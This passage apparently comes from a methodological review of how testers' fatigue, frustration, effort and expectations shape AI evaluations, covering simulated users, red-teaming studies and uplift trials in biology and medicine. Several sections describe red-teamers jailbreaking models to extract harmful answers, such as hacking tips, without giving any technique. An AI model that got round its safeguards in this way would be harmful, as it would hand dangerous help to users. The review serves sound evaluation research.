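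The result for anger is fragile. The tests that compared pairs of groups treated each participant's two requests as separate observations, although requests from the same person are probably similar. In the worst case, where each participant's two ratings always matched, and assuming equal group sizes, praise would still beat neutral wording after correction for multiple comparisons, but anger would not. Bernays and colleagues also excluded 64 people, nearly a third of the sample, for not following the instructions. If some emotions made people more likely to stray from the instructions, the remaining groups were not fully comparable.

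Even so, nothing here suggests that anger made the model's work worse. Anger had little chance to do so, because participants had to send exactly two follow-up requests and couldn't give up early. They were also acting out an assigned emotion, and someone told to sound angry may still write a careful request.

In a second task, GPT-4o was asked whether the company should warn its customers if doing so could cost 200 jobs. According to the results section, the model put less weight on the public interest when participants were angry, but according to the abstract, it put less weight on the company's interests. Neither overall test reached significance (p = .053 and .056), so the task provides little evidence for either claim.

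Later in the experiment, participants wrote an email, without AI, to a fictional subordinate who had forgotten a safety test. Those who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more hostile emails than those who had praised it, with average hostility ratings of 2.08 and 1.21 out of 5. The difference may be due as much to praise reducing hostility as to blame increasing it. In either case, a role that a tester is hired to play in one session, such as an angry user, could affect how they behave in the next.

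### Simulated users compared with real ones

In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios with simulated users and real people. The scenarios included job negotiations and conversations in which the AI had a reason to hide something. In 2,000 simulated conversations, the user's extraversion and agreeableness strongly influenced the outcome, especially in the negotiations. With 290 real participants, these traits mattered much less, and features of the AI mattered more, above all whether it revealed its reasoning.

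Simulated users may therefore exaggerate personality. Cohen and colleagues cite a replication of 156 psychology experiments in which language models produced effects two to three times as large as those in people. But their own comparison can't show this reliably for agreeableness, because only 25 of the 290 participants were disagreeable, compared with half of the simulated users. That uneven split makes the margin of error about 1.8 times as wide as an even split would, and one scenario had only two disagreeable participants.

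In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared success rates directly. They chose 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on five earlier runs of each task with a simulated customer. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout.

Success rates with American participants and with simulated customers differed by an average of 15.1 points per level. On tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Where it had succeeded in three of five, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The method accounts for some of the gap between 0% and 30.8%, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time. That doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%,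 though three tasks per level is a small sample.

The simulated customers were also too polite. "Please", "thank you", apologies and similar phrases appeared in 39.2% of their messages and 19.9% of people's, although both groups wrote messages of similar length. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones. They judged the customer solely to blame in 62.2% of the human conversations and 40.0% of the simulated ones. People misunderstood the task, expressed themselves ambiguously or did only part of what the instructions asked. Tiredness could plausibly cause these errors, and simulated customers make fewer of them unless someone builds them in.

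Even the decision to continue or quit varies greatly between simulators. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations in which 51.24% of customers left their contact details with a merchant. When general-purpose language models played the customers, between 5.8% and 79.7% did so, depending on the model. With models designed for role-play, the rate was too low, at 9.9% to 26.2%. An evaluator who chooses one of these models is therefore also choosing, probably unknowingly, how easily the simulated customer gives up.

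### How much the choice of simulator matters

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested one agent, GPT-5.5, and changed only the model that played the user. Across 375 tasks from telecoms, airlines, retail and banking, the agent's mean score ranged from .644 with GPT-5.4-mini as the user to .796 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each pairing attempted each task only once, but chance can't explain a gap of 15 points, because the margin of error would be about six points even if a third of the outcomes differed between the two users.

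That gap is nearly as large as the 18.3-point drop from all three bad traits in ECom-Bench and much larger than the drop from anger. The benchmarks and agents differ, so the comparison is rough. But if a researcher used one simulator for calm users and another for angry ones, switching simulators could easily affect the results much more than the anger does.

Jain and Sandhu also checked whether the simulated users followed their instructions. The most common fault was giving information too early. The instructions told users to wait until the agent asked, but one opened a conversation with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and a phone number. This lowered the agent's success rate by only about four points on average, and the direction of the effect varied. But among successful conversations, agents made about one fewer tool call when the user had volunteered too much. A simulator that does this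 would imitate a terse user poorly, because it gives facts that a terse person would leave out.

Their measure covers obedience to the instructions, not resemblance to people. A simulated user can follow an unrealistic script perfectly.

Measures of realism also have gaps. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in a simulated user, including quitting early, approving broken work and favouring one agent. They then checked whether existing quality measures gave the faulty conversations lower scores. Three sets of measures caught six, five and six of the faults, and a fourth caught none. All four missed the favouritism.

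Two of the planted faults look like things a tired person might do. In one, the simulated user approved work despite errors or missing parts. VISTA, one of the earlier sets of measures, had none that penalised this. Its best measure ranked the careless users above the normal ones about 99 times in 100 when comparing whole groups of conversations.

The other fault was stopping early. Zhou and colleagues used a standard simulator that wrote more messages per conversation than real users did. Cutting its conversations short brought them closer to the length of real ones, which raised some of the researchers' own realism scores. A simulated user can therefore look more lifelike because stopping early offsets its tendency to write too many messages.

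Their new measures caught all ten faults, but they designed both the faults and the measures. They also counted a fault as caught if any single measure fell reliably, however slightly. For early stopping, the best measure gave the faulty conversation a lower score in only 56% of pairs, counting ties as half. They also used the new measures to compare six simulators on ranking agents, matching the behaviour of real users as a group and staying true to individual users. No simulator came first at all three.

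### What a simulated tired user can and cannot show

A researcher can simulate a tired user in two ways. One is to tell the model playing the user that the user is exhausted and let it improvise. This mostly tests what that model associates with exhaustion, which may be yawns and complaints in otherwise complete and polite messages. The other is to specify behavior, such as writing half as many words as usual, not trying again after a refusal, and approving without checking.

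The choice of simulator can decide the result. Shim and colleagues compared their software with a simulator whose instructions simply described the bad behaviour. When the simulated users were impatient and wrote in fragments, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on bookings fell by 12.6 points with the software and by 1.1 points with the other simulator. People who compared conversations from the two mostly found the software's more realistic, but this didn't test whether either simulator matched real customers.

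A simulation in which the user's behavior is specified can show how much a habit harms an agent's performance and which of two agents copes better with it, but not how common the habit is among tired people. Suppose that giving up after the first refusal lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points. If rested testers give up that soon in 10% of sessions and tired ones in 25%, tiredness lowers the success rate by 3 points through this habit. Researchers can estimate the 20 points by simulation, but they have to observe people to get the 10% and the 25%.

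The simulation also can't show what else changes when people get tired. A tired tester may give up sooner, but may also skip pleasantries and get to the point, or stop reading the answers and miss a mistake. If the simulation includes only the habits its designer thought of, the total could be too high or too low.

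## How do distress, fatigue and effort shape what red-teamers find?

When a red-teamer reports no failures, either the model withstood every attack or the red-teamer stopped before finding one that worked. Readers can't tell which happened unless the report includes how hard the red-teamer tried. A red-teamer who gives up makes the model look safer, whereas a customer who gives up on a chatbot leaves a task unfinished, which lowers the chatbot's score.

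### The cost of stopping early

Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of exposing a failure. The chance that *n* attempts expose at least one is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of producing a failure, a tester has an 87% chance of finding at least one in 100 attempts and a 55% chance in 40. A tester who tires after 40 attempts will report a clean result 45% of the time, compared with 13% for a tester who completes all 100 on the same model.

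The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so each has a 2% chance of exposing a failure regardless of earlier results. Tired or bored testers may break this assumption by sending small variations on an idea that has already not worked. If they work in batches of five variations that always succeed or fail together, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 20 independent ones, and the chance of exposing at least one failure drops to 33%.

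Knowing the number of attempts helps readers interpret a result with no failures. If the attempts are independent, finding no failures in 100 rules out failure rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, while finding none in 40 rules out only rates above about 7%.

Stopping early does less damage if the evaluator reports the share of attempts that succeeded. As long as the decision to stop doesn't depend on the results, 40 independent attempts give the same rate on average as 100, only less precisely. But if the true rate is 2% and testers all stop at their first success, their individual success rates will average about 8%.

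Some evaluators measure how much effort an attack takes. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), 40 red-teamers attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five settings that controlled how much computing it did before answering. Measured by the average number of attempts needed to get a forbidden answer, the model was weakest at the lowest setting. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measures how long its experts need to find a jailbreak, a technique that overrides a model's safeguards. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, that time rose 40-fold for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

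When a model's safety is measured by how long an expert takes to break it, a tired expert can make the model look safer by working slowly. Tiredness is very unlikely to explain a 40-fold difference in time, but it could explain the difference between six hours and eight.

### Distress in the KAIST study

Kim and colleagues, mostly at the South Korean university KAIST, took the most detailed measurements of red-teamers' moods. In their 45-minute sessions, the twenty participants tried 82 times to elicit the stereotype about regional universities. They judged 52 attempts successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. The success rate is 63% if the ambiguous attempts count as failures and 80% if they count as successes.

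Participants' distress and negative affect both rose sharply between the start and end of the task, with effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) of 1.08 and 1.00. This *d* is the average rise divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes were normally distributed, a *d* of 1.08 would mean that about six in seven participants became more distressed. Positive affect hardly changed, so participants became more upset but not noticeably less alert or interested.

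On the 1-to-10 workload scales, participants rated effort highest on average (8.40), followed by mental demand (7.00), performance (6.50), frustration (5.75), time pressure (5.45) and physical demand (4.05). Frustration ratings varied a lot between people (standard deviation 2.45).

More frustrated participants also had larger rises in negative affect (*r* = .54), though with only 20 people, the 95% interval runs from about .12 to .79. The number of successful attacks correlated with what the paper calls "bias detection sensitivity" (*r* = .49, 95% interval about .06 to .77). Kim and colleagues report no significant correlation between frustration and success, so the study provides no evidence that frustrated participants found fewer failures.

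Such a correlation would be hard to interpret anyway, because a successful attack meant reading an insult to one's own group, which could itself be upsetting. One participant said that succeeding so well had made them angry, and another felt more relieved when an attack failed. The study shows that mood changed during testing, but it can't establish whether this affected what participants found.

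The study also had no control group, so 45 minutes of any hard mental work might have raised distress too, as might reading offensive text without having to provoke it. Participants also marked their own attempts. Some found this difficult when an answer hurt them but cited statistics, and many made themselves mark such answers as safe. Distress could therefore make testers mark too harshly, or too leniently if they overcorrect for it.

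Distress didn't make most participants want to stop. Fourteen of the twenty said 45 minutes was too short, and only one asked to finish early. Some used their unease as a sign that a conversation was worth pursuing, so distress may have helped them find failures. But the participants had a personal stake in the subject, and Kim and colleagues had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. Testers without that motivation or screening might react differently.

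### Practice and fatigue in the same session

Most participants struggled at first, then improved markedly after their first success. When testers improve with practice like this, those who stop early miss their most productive attempts. Fatigue instead makes later attempts the least productive, so testers who stop early miss less. The table compares three invented cases.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one failure found in 40 attempts | At least one found in 100 |
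| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% throughout | 55% | 87% |
| 1% for the first 40, then 3% (practice) | 33% | 89% |
| 3% for the first 40, then 1% (fatigue) | 70% | 84% |

The three cases look similar after 100 attempts, but after 40, the chance of having found a failure is more than twice as high with fatigue as with practice. In a real session, practice and fatigue probably overlap, so a steady success rate doesn't show that testers stayed fresh. Their growing skill may have hidden their tiredness. An evaluator who shortens sessions to avoid fatigue could also end up with only beginners' attempts.

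### Differences between red-teamers

Red-teamers can contribute unevenly. In an early Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks from 324 American crowdworkers. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, or around 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30.

With such uneven contributions, differences between testers average out more slowly than the headcount suggests. If *s* is each person's share of the attacks, the effective number of testers is

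1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*₃₂₄²).

This gives at most about 77, even if everyone within each group contributed equally. A change in mood among the 50 prolific workers would move the overall average four times as much as the same change among everyone else.

Some workers were also much better than others at getting harmful answers. Ganguli and colleagues checked whether this had distorted their comparisons between models by fitting a statistical model with a separate term for each person's average effectiveness, and the main results held. They had also assigned workers to models at random, without telling them which model they faced, so workers couldn't try less hard against a model they preferred.

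Pay may also have affected effort. Most workers earned a fixed amount for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some reused the same sentence with a few words changed, giving little thought to whether it would work. Evaluators learn much less from 100 attempts like these than from 100 varied ones, and workers can repeat themselves this way even when they aren't tired.

The workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined. When three reviewers rated a sample of the conversations, they agreed little with the original workers or each other (a kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). Because the ratings were so open to interpretation, a red-teamer's mood could affect the rating as well as the attack.

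Automated marking removes the effect of the marker's mood, but evaluators still disagree about what counts as harm. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two older Llama models. One evaluator judged 4.4% of attacks on Llama 2 and 1.9% of those on Llama 3 successful. Another reversed the order, with 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. A human annotator found little difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%. Only the second evaluator's gap, which favoured Llama 2, remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it arose largely because that evaluator flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. If a rested team and a tired team used different evaluators, the difference in their success rates would be weak evidence of an effect of tiredness.

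### Instructions to red-teamers

The people who organise a red-teaming exercise also influence what it finds. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 were automated. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, rewards from fixed payments to prize money, and instructions from a single line to several hundred words of rules and suggestions.

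To measure the effect of instructions, the researchers started with five real sets of instructions written for people, including those that Ganguli and colleagues and Kim and colleagues used. An AI model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For each version, the same model wrote and refined 100 attacks, which the researchers ran against five target models. Of the 22,500 simulated attempts, 20,812 produced usable results. Another AI model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

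| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

The evidence for these differences is weaker than 20,812 results might suggest. Feffer and colleagues didn't vary length, examples or definitions experimentally. Each of the five original sets either had examples or lacked them, so the comparison is between two small groups of instructions that also differ in other ways. The same applies to definitions. (The researchers did vary the level of detail about the harm, and success rates were 18.3% for the broadest descriptions, 16.1% for the middle level and 17.3% for the most specific.)

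Feffer and colleagues found the same main patterns when they used a stronger, proprietary model as the attacker or the target. But none of the attackers were people, so the experiment can't show how instructions affect human persistence or frustration. Participants in the KAIST study kept their written guidance open while they worked and said more relevant examples would have helped. Good examples might both give people ideas and spare them some early failures, so giving examples to only one team would confound a study of testers' moods.

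### Pressure from managers

In some workplaces, red-teamers stop because their managers want them to. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. One said that on the fifth day of testing, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another had found a way to interrupt the sensors behind an AI weather service, and his superiors were furious and ordered the team to halt its attacks.

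This kind of pressure can produce a clean record even if testers are rested and eager to continue. It is probably strongest when a failure would cost the company most. Eleven interviewees said that red-teaming began only after the software was built, when fixing a serious flaw could mean expensive changes and a delayed release.

Red-teamers were often in a poor position to resist. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Working closely with the defenders could also narrow where red-teamers looked. One interviewee said red-teamers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for faults in predictable places.

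These are individual accounts, and Ren and colleagues recruited some interviewees through earlier ones, so their study can't establish how common such pressure is. But given these accounts, an evaluator can't assume testers stopped because they were tired or out of ideas.

### Strain over months of testing

Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' interviews offered no formal psychological support. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teaming carries risks beyond those of content moderation. Moderators read harmful material that someone else produced, but red-teamers have to think like malicious users and help produce it. Red-teamers in earlier interviews and press reports described guilt, poor sleep, nightmares and intrusive thoughts.

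Knowing that a chatbot isn't a person may not fully protect red-teamers from distress. Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who gave electric shocks to a virtual character showed physical signs of stress, even though they knew it wasn't real. Their reaction was weaker but still present when they communicated with the character only by text. The paper presents no new measurements of red-teamers, though, and the accounts it draws on can't show how many are affected.

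A wellbeing survey by Ganguli and colleagues had much more positive results. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average was 0.31 for "upset" and 1.73 for "attentive". But the 49 responses came from 15 people who reviewed other people's conversations, not from the hundreds who carried out the attacks. The survey was optional, and reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it.

Protecting testers can also affect which failures they find. Ganguli and colleagues told red-teamers to avoid topics they might find upsetting. In a sample of 1,000 attacks, child abuse and self-harm were among the less common topics. There are good reasons to let people avoid such subjects, but a low number of failures on them may only mean that few people tested them.

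Warnings about the work also influence who signs up. For *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), researchers held design sessions with 15 people who create such tasks, 11 workers and three representatives of crowdsourcing platforms. The groups disagreed about how to communicate the risks. Some testers may sign up after a vague warning and quit halfway, but a blunt warning may put off people who would have done the work well.

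Over months, strain can change who is on a team. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees described a team that tested for AI-generated pornography, where men who found the work distressing moved to other tasks or left, and managers gradually gave the work to women. A Korean news article, 이 (2026), *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"), cites a *Financial Times* report that several AISI employees had taken leave for mental health reasons. The article attributes the strain to studying AI's potential dangers, which differs from distress at reading abusive text. If the most skilled testers leave for either reason, their replacements may take longer to break the next model, and some of that model's apparent improvement would then come from the change of staff.

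## Do participants' frustration and expectations distort trials of AI assistance?

Uplift trials compare participants who use the AI system with participants who work without it. Most red-teaming exercises have no comparison group, so readers have to guess how much a tired team missed. Random assignment stops the moods people arrive in from systematically favouring either group, but it can't prevent bias from moods that begin once people know which group they are in.

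### Moods before and after assignment

As with Ines's coin tosses, one group may still get more of the tired people by luck. The usual margin of error already accounts for that and for any other differences between people before the trial starts, including differences nobody measured.

Wrong answers from the AI may annoy the people who use it during the trial. This annoyance is a mediator, one of the ways access affects results, so a researcher who wants to measure the full effect of access should not adjust for it. People in the control group may resent not having the AI. Their resentment also comes from the assignment, but it has nothing to do with what the AI can do, and it can make the AI look more useful by lowering the control group's results.

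### Eight weeks in a biology laboratory

The largest trial of AI assistance in a physical laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants worked alone, using non-dangerous materials, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions.

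The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The AI group did better on some single tasks, especially cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with no benefit.

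So few participants finished that a little more persistence in the AI group could have reversed the main result. Two more completions would have raised that group's rate to 7.8%. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. The trial ended up with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it was unlikely to detect a smaller effect of discouragement.

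The design balanced time of day, a likely source of tiredness, between the two groups. Participants came either in the morning or in the afternoon, and Active Site randomised each set separately, so neither group had more than its share of afternoon workers. Active Site did this because of laboratory space, not fatigue. But the two groups worked in separate rooms. If a machine had broken down or morale had fallen in one room, only one group would have been affected, and random assignment would not have prevented that.

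In each group, 64 people came to at least 35 of the 39 sessions, so attendance doesn't suggest that either group became discouraged sooner. But participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing the study, which gave them a reason to come even if they had given up hope of growing any cells.

### Frustration in the two groups

Participants also filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire every day for each task they had worked on. Hong and colleagues averaged each person's ratings by week. The table shows the group averages.

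| Scale | Internet, week 1 | AI, week 1 | Internet, week 8 | AI, week 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Physical demand | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Time pressure | 3.7 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Performance | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Effort | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Frustration | 5.1 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.1 |

Hong and colleagues describe the groups' frustration, effort and performance ratings as similar. For frustration, the averages were identical in week 1, and the AI group's was 0.4 points lower in week 8. The standard deviations that week were 2.0 and 2.2. If about 64 people in each group gave ratings, the 95% interval for the difference is

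−0.4 ± 1.96 × √(2.0²/64 + 2.2²/64) ≈ −1.1 to +0.3.

The AI group may have been slightly more frustrated than the internet group, or about half a standard deviation less frustrated. Half a standard deviation is a fairly large difference for a mood rating.

Finding no significant difference between two groups doesn't show that they are equal. To show that, researchers would decide in advance how large a difference counts as negligible, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If the limit were half a point, the week 8 result would fail this test. Even reducing the margin of error to half a point would take about 136 people per group.

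The groups' performance ratings look clearly different. In week 1 the AI group's average was 0.8 points higher, with an interval of about 0.3 to 1.3 if nearly everyone responded. The difference would then remain significant after correcting for all twelve comparisons in the table. On NASA's standard scale a high number means poor performance, so the AI group may have felt less successful from the start, or more successful if the trial reversed the scale.

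These ratings also have no baseline, because participants had already started using their assigned tools in week 1. Even the surveys labelled "baseline", on self-confidence, perfectionism and attitudes to AI, took place in the fifth session. Perfectionism probably doesn't change in a week, but attitudes to AI might if someone has just spent four sessions using it or has just been refused it.

People also rated only the tasks they had worked on. Someone who got fed up with assembling DNA and switched to growing cells would no longer report any frustration about DNA. The AI group got further on average, with more of its members reaching 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, so they may have been rating harder work. If so, similar frustration ratings could mean that AI made the same work less frustrating.

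### Changing beliefs about the tool

Between weeks 2 and 8, people in the AI group came to think that AI was helping them less, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Hong and colleagues argue that because workload ratings were similar, the AI group's disappointment reflects the limits of the tools rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

That is plausible, since the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. But the ratings are too imprecise to support the argument much. The internet group also gained faith in AI without using it in the trial. Weeks of failed experiments alone may have made the tool they lacked look attractive.

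Either belief could have changed the result. People who lose faith in a chatbot may stop asking it questions, including ones it could have answered, which lowers the measured benefit. People who feel disadvantaged may try less hard, which raises the measured benefit, or try harder to prove they can manage, which lowers it. The trial wasn't designed to separate these possibilities.

The records of AI use don't show whether persisting with the models improved results. Some participants hardly used them, while the heaviest user generated 1.4 million tokens. For each standard deviation of extra use, the odds of success at cell culture were 1.39 times as high, but the interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier use may have helped a great deal or not at all. Participants also chose how much to use the models, and someone may ask more questions because they are keen or because their cells keep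 dying. To measure the effect of persistence, researchers would have to randomise it, for example by requiring some participants to keep asking for a set time before giving up on the tool.

In a post for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, one of the people behind the trial writes that such studies measure a model's capability and people's ability to use it together. Many participants may be slow to learn how to get the most from a model. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, for instance, although a photograph of sick cells might have helped the model find the problem. (The post adds that more data would be needed to know whether uploading images helps.)

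### Models that do better without people

When a model scores higher alone than with a person using it, one possible cause is the person's impatience. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that people did much better with AI than without it, but much worse than the AI did alone. The 57 participants worked on biology questions and coding problems, with or without AI, for up to 13 hours on the longest task.

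AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a large benefit of about three and a half times. The paper describes participants with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The best model alone scored higher than participants with AI on a test of molecular biology (49.2% versus 25.3%) and on LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions (60.5% versus 42.2%). On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test, participants with AI scored higher than the best model alone (27.8% versus 21.1%).

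The study's conditions give some reason to suspect that participants made little effort. Most of those who answered written questions earned an hourly wage with no reward for correct answers. They could also stop if they felt they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint. Ten people shared 206 of these questions over two months, which must have been tedious at times.

But more effort might not have closed the gap. The models got their scores after reading each question once, so a participant could have matched the best model's score within minutes by pasting in each whole question and copying the answer. Some participants may have lost points by working harder than that. Of those with AI, 83.1% tried to check what the models told them, and Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. However, participants didn't know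 which model was best, and someone who cares about getting an answer right has good reason to check it.

Zhang and colleagues' records could help to separate the explanations. Participants submitted their best guess every 30 minutes, and the scores of those with AI rose over time on most tests. If people were still improving when they chose to stop, stopping early probably lowered their scores. Researchers could check the chat logs to see whether the model had already given the right answer. If it had, the participant's error was due to poor judgement rather than a lack of persistence. Offering a randomly chosen half of the participants a bonus for correct answers would test the role of effort directly. If the bonus closed a third of the gap, at least that much would have come from effort.

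Zhang and colleagues used a language model to label emotions in the notes that participants wrote after each task, and estimated that AI access made expressions of frustration 38.6 percentage points more common. This result is hard to interpret because the two groups answered different questions. Participants with AI were asked to describe moments when the model was "unhelpful, misleading, or frustrating", which would tend to prompt reports of frustration. Those without AI were asked about being stuck and about roadblocks, in questions that didn't mention frustration.

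In the same study, however, participants with AI generally rated the tasks as easier. The statistical model also estimated that AI made expressions of being overwhelmed 39.5 points more common, although a smaller share of participants with AI than without it ever expressed this (10.4% against 20.6%). The estimate is per response and the shares are per person, but such a sharp contrast is still a reason not to rely on either.

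The order of the tasks could also have influenced moods. The ten people who answered written questions alternated between working with and without AI, which prevents a slow decline in energy over two months from favouring either condition. But the fixed alternation also meant that, after the first task, every task with AI immediately followed one without it, and vice versa. If working without AI left people exhausted, they would have carried that exhaustion into the next AI task every time. A random order would have spread such after-effects more evenly.

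### Where medical advice gets lost

A much larger trial shows more precisely where people fail to benefit from a model's knowledge. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

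When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the AI groups' odds of naming one. The groups were about equal at choosing what to do.

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions and found them in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Averaged over the three models, this was about 26 percentage points lower than when the models were tested without participants. The rate in participants' final answers was at least another 34 points lower.

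The first loss is partly due to missing information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message described only part of the problem, and in nine of those the participant never added more symptoms. The second loss comes from how people used the replies. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

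An impatient person could easily cause both losses by typing one short sentence and then skimming the reply. A careful person with no medical knowledge could too, because they wouldn't know which symptoms matter or which suggestion to believe. The transcripts alone aren't enough to tell these two explanations apart. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated users, who scored higher. Simulated users don't get bored, but they also read and describe scenarios differently from people, so their higher scores don't show that boredom was the problem.

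The participants were also only pretending to be ill. Someone with a real, frightening headache would care much more about the answer and might read it more carefully, but might also be in too much pain to type more than a few words.

### No placebo for a chatbot

Participants' expectations can change results even if they never feel frustrated. Rosenthal's experiments on expectancy studied what experimenters expected of their subjects, but subjects in an uplift trial have expectations too. Someone who believes that AI makes the task easy may start with more confidence and try more things. Drug trials hide who is getting the treatment by giving the control group a placebo. Trials of AI assistance have no equivalent, because people can tell whether they are talking to a capable chatbot.

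The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed saw this as a basic limit of uplift trials. Researchers can still hide which group each participant was in from the people who score the work or analyse the data. Active Site did this by mixing laboratory samples from both groups before testing them. This keeps scorers' hopes from affecting the results, but it doesn't control how hard the participants work.

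Some procedures may strengthen participants' expectations. After every task, Zhang and colleagues asked participants without AI which roadblocks they suspected AI might have helped them overcome. One wrote that the questions "would have been way easier with an LLM". For people who alternated between conditions, the question regularly reminded them of the help they were missing and probably lowered their motivation.

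Frustrated participants in the control group can also cheat by using AI. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees contrasted this with drug trials, where the control group probably can't get the drug. Active Site blocked AI tools on its computers, but four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted using AI at least once. Excluding them didn't change any conclusions. In a trial with less enforcement, the most discouraged control participants might be the most likely to cheat, and their better results would make the AI's benefit look smaller.

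Paskov and colleagues write that researchers have to choose whether to treat expectations as a confound or as part of realistic AI use. The choice depends on what the result is for. Suppose people who have never heard of the trial succeed at a task 20% of the time. The model's actual help raises this to 28%, and enthusiasm about having AI raises it to 30%. In the control group, disappointment lowers success to 17%. The trial then reports a benefit of 13 points (30 − 17).

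A company that wants to predict what will happen when it gives its staff the model should use the 10-point figure, since the staff will probably be enthusiastic too. A researcher who wants to isolate the model's help should use 8 points. Both should exclude the three points that come from the control group's disappointment, which is nearly always a distortion because people outside a trial don't usually learn that they have just lost a draw for an AI assistant.

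The size of these effects in practice is uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain most of the benefit that Zhang and colleagues found. On a test about handling human pathogens, participants scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it. The models alone averaged 41.1%, so their answers could account for the gain without any effect from participants' enthusiasm. Such effects could much more easily explain a benefit of only a few points.

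### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR (2026) ran a trial from February to June 2025 in which experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), yet *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) reports that they thought AI was speeding them up. Their confidence in the tools evidently didn't make them faster, though it may have made the work more pleasant.

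METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. This time, those ten took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the newcomers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

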